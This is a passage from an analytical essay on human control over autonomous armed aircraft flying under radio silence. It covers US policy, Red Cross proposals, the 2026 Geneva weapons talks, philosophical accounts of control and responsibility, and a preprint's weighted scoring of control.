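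Another clause could affect the default rule. It requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can prevent the use of an AI system on which American forces depend. The context suggests that the White House was thinking mainly of suppliers who might switch off their software. But an official who wanted the aircraft to strike without confirmation could cite the clause's literal wording against "return unless confirmed", because that rule lets an enemy prevent a strike by jamming communications.

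In the CSIS paper on defining autonomy, Bondar and Mande argue that the software which combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right, along with the drone that delivers the explosive. This would matter a good deal for silent missions, because when people make nearly all the decisions before launch, an error by the targeting software at headquarters can do as much harm as an error on the aircraft. The directive's senior review currently concentrates on what the weapon does after someone activates it.

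The Pentagon is meanwhile preparing to buy and use many more uncrewed systems. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a memo of 30 November calls for the command to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027. The deadlines she lists cover congressional authority, career fields and the choice of a commander, but not the update to the directive. The directive would bind the new command too, since it applies to every combatant command.

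### The Red Cross proposals and the Geneva draft

In May 2021, the ICRC recommended that states adopt a treaty banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It proposed regulating the rest by combining limits on the types of target, limits on duration, area and scale, limits on the situations of use (for example, only places without civilians), and requirements for "human-machine interaction". These requirements are meant to ensure effective human supervision and timely intervention and deactivation. The ICRC repeated its call for the two bans and for restrictions in November 2026, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

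A strike on an air-defence radar avoids the ban on targeting people, even though it may kill the crew. Whether it avoids the ban on unpredictable weapons depends on what the commander approved. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) describes the general problem that the operator of such a weapon may not know exactly which target it will strike, or when and where. A commander who approves a fixed site knows all three, but one who approves a target class knows only that the strike will fall within the approved area and time window. The smaller these are, the stronger the case that the effects are predictable.

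The negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict arms such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus. In May 2023 their group of governmental experts agreed in a report that states should, when necessary, limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the scale of operations, and train the people who use the weapons. An air force can do all of this before an aircraft takes off, and the agreed measures did not include deactivation in flight.

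The group finished a fuller text in September 2026. Its final report contains "elements for an instrument" that could be a basis for negotiation, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). Press accounts give more detail on what delegations removed than on what they kept. The American and Russian delegations secured several cuts over about 15 hours on the last day, according to Glavcom's *ШІ отримує більше свободи*, a Ukrainian summary of a Washington Post article based on three people familiar with the closed sessions. The cuts included requirements that AI systems act predictably and reliably, a duty to take ethical considerations into account, and a rule that a person must check military targets identified by AI before a strike.

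To comply with that last rule on a silent mission, an air force would have had to approve particular targets before launch or break radio silence. An analyst on the ground can check a fixed site in the afternoon, but when the approval covers a target class, the aircraft's software identifies the individual radar at 02:00, when no one can check it. Without the rule, air forces can still approve a target class, provided that states accept the limits set beforehand as sufficient.

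### Which duties need a link

The table sorts the main requirements by when people can meet them for an aircraft under radio silence. Some bind only American forces, and others are nonbinding proposals.

| Requirement | Origin | When people can meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the types of target | Red Cross 2021; Geneva report 2023 | Before launch |
| Limit area, duration and scale | Red Cross 2021; Geneva report 2023; for time and area also the Department of Defense | Before launch |
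| Test the weapon, train its users, review its legality | Department of Defense | Before launch |
| Stop when an engagement goes outside its limits | Department of Defense | Before launch, by programming the aircraft to stop |
| Use the weapon only where there are no civilians | Red Cross 2021 | Before launch as a forecast; noticing new arrivals needs fresh information and a link |
| Check each target that AI identifies | Geneva draft until September 2026 | Before launch for a fixed site; by two-way contact for a target class |
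| Monitor the system and correct it | White House | Between flights; during a flight only by two-way contact |
| Get more operator input before continuing | Department of Defense, as the alternative to stopping | During the flight, by contact |
| Supervise the weapon effectively | Red Cross 2021 | During the flight, by two-way contact |
| Intervene and deactivate in time | Red Cross 2021 | During the flight, by at least a receive-only link |

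The Red Cross wants a "combination" of its measures, so it is not entirely clear whether a weapon must satisfy all of them. If a very small area and a short search can make up for missing supervision, a strike under radio silence on a radar in an empty valley might be acceptable. If every measure is compulsory, a jet that nobody can contact does not comply, however careful the planning was.

### How states argue over intervention

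The United States has long resisted "human control" as the standard. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva group, it argued that an operator who reflexively approves whatever the system recommends controls the weapon but exercises little judgment. On this view, a live link for supervising the aircraft in flight adds little by itself, and careful work before launch may be worth more. The argument is fair for a bored operator with seconds to decide, but it doesn't answer the case of the refugees, where an attentive person who could see the scene would probably have held fire.

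Britain comes closest to endorsing approval before launch. Its 2022 policy on defence AI calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Depending on the circumstances, this can mean real-time supervision or control through the limits that people set for the system. Britain has also maintained that existing law is sufficient and has opposed a new treaty.

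Britain, the United States and four other governments have proposed that states consider weapons that destroy or deactivate themselves. A timer that switches off a loitering munition at 02:15 is a kind of deactivation that needs no communications link, but it handles only the cases its designers expected.

China's wording on this point is the strictest but perhaps has the least effect. In a 2022 paper for the group, China called autonomous weapons acceptable if people can suspend them at any time. Read literally, this condition would rule out a silent jet whose receiver the enemy has jammed. But China calls a weapon unacceptable only if it has five features together, including that nobody can end the mission once it has begun and that the weapon teaches itself beyond what people expected. A jammed jet with fixed software has the first feature but not the second, so it would be neither acceptable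 nor unacceptable. Few weapons that anyone is likely to build would have all five.

Russia accepts in its papers that people should keep control, and it lists intervention and deactivation among the ways to do so, along with limits on targets, time and area. But it wants each state to choose its own form of control and rejects binding rules, which leaves the choice with the force that flies the mission.

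States that seek a treaty want it to require both limits set before launch and a means of intervening afterward. Their best argument is that a rule for intervention covers events that planners failed to foresee when they set the limits. However, many accepted weapons, including older cruise missiles and most homing missiles, give nobody a chance to intervene after launch. A flat requirement for intervention would ban these weapons, and few governments would sign it.

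Drafters could soften the rule with words such as "where feasible", but its effect would then depend largely on what counts as infeasible. If an air force could cite its own decision to keep radio silence, the requirement would not apply on the very missions where people have the least information. To prevent this, drafters could have feasibility judged at the planning stage and require a receive-only link and an officer with recall authority on any mission against a target class. The enemy could still jam the link, so drafters would also need a default rule for that case. There is little agreement on one in either the accounts of the September draft or the states' published papers.

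### The November 2026 conference

The convention's members met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 for the review conference they hold every five years. Campaigners led by Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and the coalition Stop Killer Robots had asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a new protocol. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed negotiations on a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026).

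In October, 163 states backed a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee that called for negotiating an instrument that need not be binding. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), citing The Guardian, reports that more than 100 states favoured a treaty. It adds that Ukraine, which uses more drones than almost anyone, supported a protocol or was willing to accept one. Russia worked against stronger terms and drew out the talks, and the United States did not support binding rules.

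Early on 21 November, the conference agreed to give the expert group two years to develop an instrument. The group will also recommend what legal force the instrument should have, and a binding protocol remains an option, A News reported. The mandate uses the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The conference's Swiss president expects the work to clarify which weapons can be prohibited and which can only be regulated.

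Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement, although the secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Both have a point. The members have agreed for the first time to produce an instrument, but the agreement restricts no weapons before 2028 and may not restrict any afterwards.

Because the convention works by consensus, the United States and Russia can also raise their objections to the September draft again at any stage. States that want stricter rules could negotiate their own treaty outside the convention, as others did for anti-personnel mines in 1997, and keep the human check on targets and a firm rule on deactivation. The United States, Russia and China never joined the mine treaty, and an agreement on autonomous weapons without them would not bind some of the air forces most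 likely to send armed aircraft on missions under radio silence.

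## Is a person who decided hours earlier in control of the strike?

American policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" and many states want "human control", but neither phrase specifies how recent the judgment must be. In the invented mission, the commander who approved the strike at 20:00 may be asleep when the jet fires at 02:00. Philosophers have several accounts of when such a decision still counts as control. Under most of them, it does when the target is a well-checked fixed site, but the accounts differ on moving targets and target classes.

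### Deciding ahead, as patients do

Kate Devitt, an Australian philosopher and cognitive scientist, makes the most direct case for relying on the earlier decision. In *Meaningful human command* she proposes that commanders use an "advance control directive" to govern weapons they cannot reach, modelled on the directives patients write about their medical care. Patients began writing these in the 1970s to refuse treatments such as tube feeding or resuscitation near the end of life, when they could no longer speak for themselves. Devitt borrows the form of this arrangement, in which a person makes a decision, others act on it later, and the person who decided remains responsible. She doesn't recommend any particular weapon, but argues that if a military is justified in using one out of contact, it ought to have a directive that sets out the justification so that others can examine it.

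Most of the work comes before anyone writes the directive. A commander, lawyers, engineers and simulation specialists go through simulations of possible missions together. They slow the simulation when the software acts faster than people can follow, so that they can judge each step, and speed it up when the system does almost nothing for hours, so that their attention doesn't wander. For the invented mission, the team could skip most of the four-hour flight and spend an afternoon on the minutes over the valley, with the radar in place, with the radar gone, and with people camped beside the radar. Devitt describes a wargaming tool that deliberately delays messages and corrupts sensor readings, which could show the team how the software behaves on bad information.

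The finished directive that Devitt describes records more than an engagement envelope does. It covers the authorized missions and their limits, the aircraft's weak points, the terrain and weather it can cope with, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and who is responsible for what the manufacturer designed and what the commander authorized. It also specifies which records the aircraft must keep for people to review afterwards.

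Devitt prefers deciding in advance to deciding on the spot. She argues that training can speed up practised reactions but not slow, reflective reasoning, and that fatigue and stress make reasoning worse. A pilot over the valley might have a minute to weigh a radar against a column of tents. A commander and a lawyer can spend hours on the same question in the afternoon, if someone thinks to ask it. But more time doesn't guarantee good judgment, as the drone strike in Kabul showed.

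Devitt also holds commanders to the standard that medicine sets for consent. A patient's consent is invalid if doctors gave misleading or insufficient information, and a directive that follows long conversations with experts carries more weight than one that follows a single talk. Similarly, an officer who receives only part of the relevant facts has not decided freely enough to be morally responsible. Many real approvals would fail this condition. For example, a commander's signature would carry little weight if it followed a ten-minute briefing at 20:00 based on a target label that nobody had rechecked.

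### Plans as commitments

The theory of planning that the American philosopher Michael Bratman set out in the 1980s gives a more general reason to count the earlier decision as control. In this theory, an intention about the future is a commitment that governs what a person does until they give it up. People need such commitments because they have little time to think when they act, and because others have to be able to rely on them. Suppose a family decides in January to drive to the coast in July. In July they no longer ask whether to go, only which road to take, and they turn down invitations that clash with the trip. Nobody would say the family lacks control over the trip because they decided on it six months earlier.

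On this view, the six-hour gap between approval and strike is not strange. The commander decided on the strike at 20:00, the transports' crews relied on that decision, and the jet carried it out.

But Bratman's plans are also partial, and a reasonable planner stays ready to reconsider. If a flood closes the coast road, the family turns round. Under radio silence, the commander may have excellent reasons at 01:10 to drop the plan and no way to act on them. Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast because he expected to judge badly once he heard the Sirens. A commander who distrusts hasty decisions might have a similar reason to give up the chance to reconsider. This makes less sense for a headquarters that expects a new satellite picture at 00:30, because its later judgment should be better.

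How much of the plan remains open at take-off also matters. If the person approved a strike on a fixed site, the plan is nearly complete. If they approved a class of target, such as radars, someone or something still has to choose which radar to strike. One could treat that choice as a detail, like the choice of route, or as the main decision, because it determines who dies.

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, use plans in Bratman's sense to defend human oversight before a system acts. They write about office software, not weapons. Their example is an AI secretary that handles dozens of messages an hour, too many for its owner to check. Instead, she writes down the purposes of the job, what the secretary may and may not do, the values it should weigh, and when it must hand a case back. She then reads the record and corrects the instructions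 if, for instance, a week of individually sensible refusals has shut out her students.

Two parts of this scheme don't carry over to a silent aircraft. It can't hand a case back to a person, so it can only hold fire or return. Correcting its instructions after landing improves only later strikes, whereas the secretary's owner can still apologize to the student and find another hour. Baum and colleagues treat early oversight as a complement to real-time intervention, and say people should postpone using a high-risk system that can't meet their requirements rather than relax the requirements.

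### Where the comparison with patients fails

A patient's directive has authority because patients decide about their own bodies. The radar's crew and the refugees haven't agreed to anything. The law of war may permit an attack that kills them, but a commander's directive can't add to that permission. It can only show that the attacker took care. Devitt admits that the analogy is flawed. She points out that commanders also face some risk, since they can suffer lasting moral injury and may have to answer for the result. That gives us good reason to expect commanders to take the directive seriously, but it doesn't give them the authority a patient has.

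The situation may also differ from the one the signer imagined. Devitt reports that medical directives have helped some people, such as patients with dementia, but that much evidence shows no link between them and the outcomes that matter. Patients' conditions change quickly, and few planning conversations are detailed enough to cover what happens. She argues that people can restrict a machine more tightly than life restricts a patient, so planning ahead may work for a small set of functions. She also notes that the machine will not depart from what people authorized, which helps only while the authorization still fits the situation.

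A doctor or relative applies a medical directive beside the patient, and may see that the case is not the one the patient had in mind. In a strike, only the aircraft's software is present at the radar. Most patients also used these directives to refuse something, so the closest military parallel would be a list of circumstances in which the aircraft must not fire, rather than a permission to fire.

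For many critics, the deepest objection is that nobody judges the particular people the weapon kills. The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) says the fundamental ethical question is whether humanity and the public conscience allow computer-controlled processes to replace human decisions on the use of force. Defenders can cite artillery and cruise missiles as precedent for approving a strike on a fixed site, but, as in the legal debate, that precedent is much weaker for approving strikes on a class of targets.

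### A decision in every case

Some critics, including Peter Asaro, would require more than an early approval. In *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, Asaro (2012) bases his position on the human rights to life and due process. In a passage that Devitt quotes, he requires that the person who verifies targets and starts an attack have "sufficient time to be deliberative", be suitably trained and well informed, and be accountable.

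Neither an early approval nor a late one is better on all of Asaro's requirements. A commander who works through a strike in the afternoon has more time to deliberate than an operator who must confirm a target in ten seconds, and may be just as well trained. But the commander is well informed at 20:00 and less so with every hour after that.

Asaro's duty on delegation is stricter: people must not give a machine the authority to start using lethal force without a human determination that the force is legitimate "in each and every case". A commander who approves an attack on a particular radar station has made such a determination, but one who approves attacks on any radar of a certain model has not, because no individual case existed yet. Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) raises concerns about a situation like this second one, in which sensors apply stored target profiles instead of planners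 fixing the specific times and places of force.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, attribute to Asaro the view that an operator must take a "near-time decision" to start each attack. If this is required, even a strike on a fixed site fails the test when the approval is six hours old, and so do many cruise missile strikes that states have long accepted. The duty to judge each case is separate from the duty to judge it shortly beforehand, and which one a critic insists on matters greatly for a silent aircraft.

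They contrast Asaro's view with Roorda's argument that commanders keep enough control if they follow a proper targeting procedure such as NATO's. They agree with Roorda that a person can control an event without being close to it in space or time, but reject his assumption that current procedures are enough, because following a procedure doesn't guarantee that anybody understands the weapon.

### Who is responsible if nobody was in control?

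In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) asked who should be held responsible when an autonomous weapon commits what would normally be a war crime: the designers, the commanding officer or the machine itself. Designers can't foresee what a truly autonomous machine will do, and nobody can punish a machine. Sparrow wrote that we can insist that the officer take responsibility, but then officers will sometimes answer for actions "over which they had no control" (quoted in Danaher, 2017, *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, as the classic statement of the problem). Sparrow concluded that using such weapons is wrong.

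The argument for a responsibility gap gets stronger as the machine becomes more independent, but most silent strikes involve little independence. If a jet destroys the building that the commander named, the commander is responsible as usual. If it destroys a civilian truck because its software mistakes 2 per cent of trucks for radars, and the commander knew that figure, the commander accepted the risk and can be held responsible for doing so. Responsibility is hardest to assign if a language model reinterprets the order in flight and does something nobody had considered.

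In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens (2015) suggest closing the gap with a "blank check", by which a high-ranking person accepts responsibility in advance for whatever the machine does, in return for the prestige of the office. A court would then know whom to hold responsible, but the person who signs would have no more influence over the strike. Sparrow could therefore say that holding them responsible is still unfair, even though they agreed to it.

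In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, Michael Robillard denies that there is a responsibility gap to close. He argues that Sparrow is incoherent in treating the weapon as making real decisions without being responsible for them. Either the machine is an agent that can bear responsibility, or its apparent decisions are those of the people who made and sent it. The second description surely fits today's target recognition software, though it leaves open which of the many people involved is responsible.

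Baum and colleagues separate answering for a harm from deserving blame for it. They argue that a person who had the chance to take precautions against a type of harm owes the victims an account of those precautions, even if the harm was unforeseeable and nobody was at fault. Relatives of the refugees could demand to know why the boundary included the road, why the window ran past midnight, and who was assigned to recall the jet. A commander who can justify or excuse those choices doesn't deserve blame, but one who can't may. Several people can owe a full answer for the same deaths, because one person's responsibility doesn't reduce another's.

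This account suits approval before launch because precautions are what the commander controls. It also deals sensibly with luck. If two commanders approve identical strikes in two valleys, and refugees stop in only one of them, both took the same precautions and deserve the same judgment of their care, although only one has deaths to explain. However, the account's developers limit it to cases in which one person supervises the software, whereas in nearly every targeting staff several people share the oversight. They also concede that victims need recognized standing and resources to demand an answer, which families abroad usually lack when the mission is secret.

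More facts about weapons may not end this dispute. Oimann and Tollon (2024) argue that it repeats much older disagreements about what responsibility is, and that the participants often talk past one another.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven offer the most detailed definition of control, which has two conditions. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the moral reasons of the relevant people and to the relevant facts, so that it would behave differently if those reasons or facts were different. The second, tracing, requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

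The test for tracking is whether the jet's behaviour changes when one thing about the mission changes. If the radar had left the valley, the jet would find nothing and return to base, so it tracks that fact. If refugees were asleep beside the radar, the commander would want to hold fire but the jet would still shoot, so it fails to track an important reason. The jet could correctly destroy a hundred radars and still fail, because the test also covers what it would have done in other circumstances.

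*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) divides tracking into responding to the world and responding to the values, purposes and "changing instructions" of the people responsible. A jet with good sensors and no link may respond to the world but still act on the reasons people had at 20:00. After a midnight ceasefire, it would identify the radar correctly and attack it for a purpose that nobody still has. A receive-only link restores some responsiveness to the people responsible, as long as messages get through.

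Tracking doesn't strictly require a radio link. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* explains the condition mainly as a match between a system's behaviour and its controllers' reasons, rather than a causal connection between them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that designers can make the match easier by simplifying the surroundings. If a self-driving car can't handle cyclists, a city can give such cars their own lanes. Planners do the same when they send a jet against a radar on an uninhabited island at night. Few relevant facts can change there, so simple software can track most of them, and the main thing it can't track is a change of orders.

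Under this definition, even a commander who knowingly sends an indiscriminate weapon into a city has control of it, because it does what the commander wants. The commander is then guilty of a deliberate crime.

Tracing resembles how we hold a drunk driver responsible for a crash. The driver may have been incapable of steering at that moment, but chose to drink before driving. Tracing can fail even when everybody means well. Suppose the engineers know that their software misreads local trucks, but assume that commanders will allow for it. The commander accepts full responsibility for the strike, but believes the 97 per cent score from the test range. Then no single person both understands the system and feels responsible for the strike. The two philosophers call this a responsibility gap, and it is a more ordinary one than Sparrow's.

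They doubt that commanders today could reliably do better. Following Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, they list what a general would have to weigh before using an autonomous weapon, including its accuracy, its ability to comply with the law in that place, enemy tampering, and the training of the people who monitor it. The list also includes whether the staff could switch the weapon off at once, which they couldn't do on a silent mission with a jammed receiver. A commander may also fail to feel responsible, as the health professionals in TNO's pandemic simulation did.

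### The archer and the arrow

In an earlier chapter, *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Devitt treats control as a matter of degree. An expert archer who feels the wind and shoots in a lull controls the arrow, while a novice who shoots rashly doesn't, even if the arrow happens to hit. The wind can still push the arrow off course after its release. She writes that control over a projectile depends on the time between the decision and the outcome, and on the uncertainties that could affect the outcome in between.

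The commander's control depends on both the age of the decision and how quickly the target's situation changes. In the earlier model of ageing approvals, a bunker whose situation changes on average once in 1,000 hours is 99 per cent likely to be as planned six hours after approval, while a launcher whose situation changes on average every five hours is only 82 per cent likely to be as planned after one hour. The commander therefore has more control over the strike on the bunker, even though that decision is older.

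Devitt also considers weapons that can correct themselves. An arrow with automatic stabilizers is no longer under the archer's control in flight, she says, but it still follows the archer's intent. She then gives the example of a child who walks into a building after the launch and is killed. Through most of history people would have called that death terrible but not immoral, because the attacker had done everything possible. If the weapon could detect the child and abort, it seems right that it should. A death that planners could have prevented with an available safeguard is also harder to blame on bad luck.

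### Where the verdicts diverge

The table applies each account to the three kinds of approval for an aircraft that nobody can recall. It assumes planners did their work competently.

| Account | Fixed site | Chosen mobile target | Target class in an area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devitt's directive | Counts, if the information was good | Counts, if they rehearsed the places it may go | Counts only if rehearsals covered what the area holds |
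| Bratman's plans | Counts; little is left to decide | Counts until there is reason to reconsider | Doubtful; software completes the plan |
| Asaro's duty to judge each case | Met | Met if the jet hits that vehicle | Not met |
| A near-time decision | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| Tracking | Mostly met where little can change | Depends on recognition and surroundings | Met, if at all, in nearly empty areas |
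| Tracing | Met | Met if someone knows how often the jet picks the wrong vehicle | Met if someone knows and accepts the error rate |
| Time and uncertainty | Strong control | Weakens fast as the last sighting ages | Weak unless the area is quiet and the search short |

The accounts disagree most when a commander approves a class of target in an empty place. Suppose a commander, after weeks of rehearsal, sends an uncrewed jet to hunt one model of radar in uninhabited desert for 20 minutes, knowing its error rate. Devitt's directive would cover this. The tracking condition is nearly met because so little there could give anyone a reason to hold fire, and the tracing condition is met because the commander understands the weapon. Asaro would still object that no person judged the attack on the particular radar, and a smaller area or better software would not answer that objection.

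The verdicts can reverse when the work on a fixed site is poor. An officer who approves a named building from an old file has made a human determination about that one case, which on its face satisfies Asaro's duty. But the approval would fail as an informed directive, because nobody understood what the weapon would hit. Asaro would presumably point to his requirement that the person be well informed. The building in Minab had a name and a location on a list, but that did not protect the children.

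When the planner has chosen a particular mobile target, accounts of control disagree about how much the passage of time matters. If the last sighting is ten minutes old at launch and the flight is short, the approval counts as control on nearly every account. If the sighting is nine hours old, Devitt's comparison with the archer supports that conclusion much more weakly, and software that can't tell two radars of the same model apart will often fail to tie the strike to the chosen vehicle. A commitment alone, in Bratman's sense, doesn't weaken as hours pass. The planner needs a reason to reconsider it, and the passage of time alone may not be one.

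### Putting a number on control

Some researchers have tried to turn these ideas into a score. Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, a preprint from October, rate state-run cyber weapons from 0 to 1 on five points and add up the results with weights:

score = 0.25 × understanding + 0.25 × prediction + 0.30 × override + 0.10 × time to intervene + 0.10 × audit

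Understanding is highest when the developers have described the system's behaviour under all conditions of use. Prediction is highest when people can list the possible targets in advance. Override is 0 if there is no way to abort, 0.5 if aborting needs a channel that may be unavailable, and 1 if a designated operator can always abort. Time to intervene is measured from when an action becomes visible to its owner until nobody can undo it. Audit is highest if a log of every action survives and an outside body can review it.

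An aircraft that cannot be recalled scores 0 for override. It also scores 0 for time to intervene, because its owner sees nothing until the strike is over. With full marks on everything else, it can score at most 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.10 = 0.60. If the enemy shoots it down and its log is lost, the maximum is 0.50. With a working receive-only link, the aircraft would score 0.5 for override, and the maximum would rise from 0.60 to 0.75.

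The three kinds of approval differ mainly in understanding and prediction. Suppose the log survives and, using invented scores, a fixed site gets 0.9 for understanding and 1 for prediction, a chosen mobile target gets 0.8 and 0.7, and a target class gets 0.5 and 0.3. Once the aircraft is beyond recall, their overall scores are 0.58, 0.48 and 0.30. This order agrees with most of the accounts above. For comparison, in the preprint, Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, scores 0.44, and Volt Typhoon, the Chinese intrusion into American infrastructure, scores 0.66, the highest for a real operation.

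Nayak and colleagues call the weights behind these numbers illustrative and say they did not fit them to data. They found no published survey of experts that would supply weights for these five points. They give override the most weight because the EU's AI Act and the Red Cross both stress the ability to stop a system. Someone who agrees with Devitt that careful preparation matters most could reasonably give more weight to understanding and prediction. Nayak and colleagues vary the override weight from 0.15 to 0.45 and rescale the other weights so that all five still add up to 1. The table applies the same range to the silent jet.

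| Weight on override | Highest possible score beyond recall | Fixed site, no recall possible | Target class, receive-only link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.46 |

In the first two rows, people have more control over the jet that they can't recall but whose target they chose. In the last row, they have slightly more control over the jet that hunts a class of targets but has a recall link. The missions are the same in every row, so the ranking depends on how much a person cares about being able to stop a strike compared with knowing its target, which is what the philosophers disagree about.

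Adding the marks together is also a choice, and it lets a good log make up for a missing recall. Nayak and colleagues partly guard against this. They propose a pass mark for the total, which at their weights is 0.28 plus 0.70 times the chance that the most doubtful target is civilian. At a fixed military site where that chance is 5 per cent, the pass mark is about 0.32, and the silent jet passes with 0.58. But they also want each point checked separately, and override has to reach 0.93. A jet that nobody can recall fails that check against any target, and so would a cruise missile that nobody can redirect.

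The marks also depend on who gives them. When the authors had three copies of a language model score the same twelve cases, the copies agreed closely with one another but scored every real operation lower than the authors had, giving the top one 0.37 instead of 0.66. The authors describe a panel of 8 to 15 specialists in law, AI governance and military or cyber-incident work that could set better weights, but they have not convened it. The panel's weights would show how specialists rank the five points, but not whether a commander who can't call back a jet is 60 per cent in control of it.
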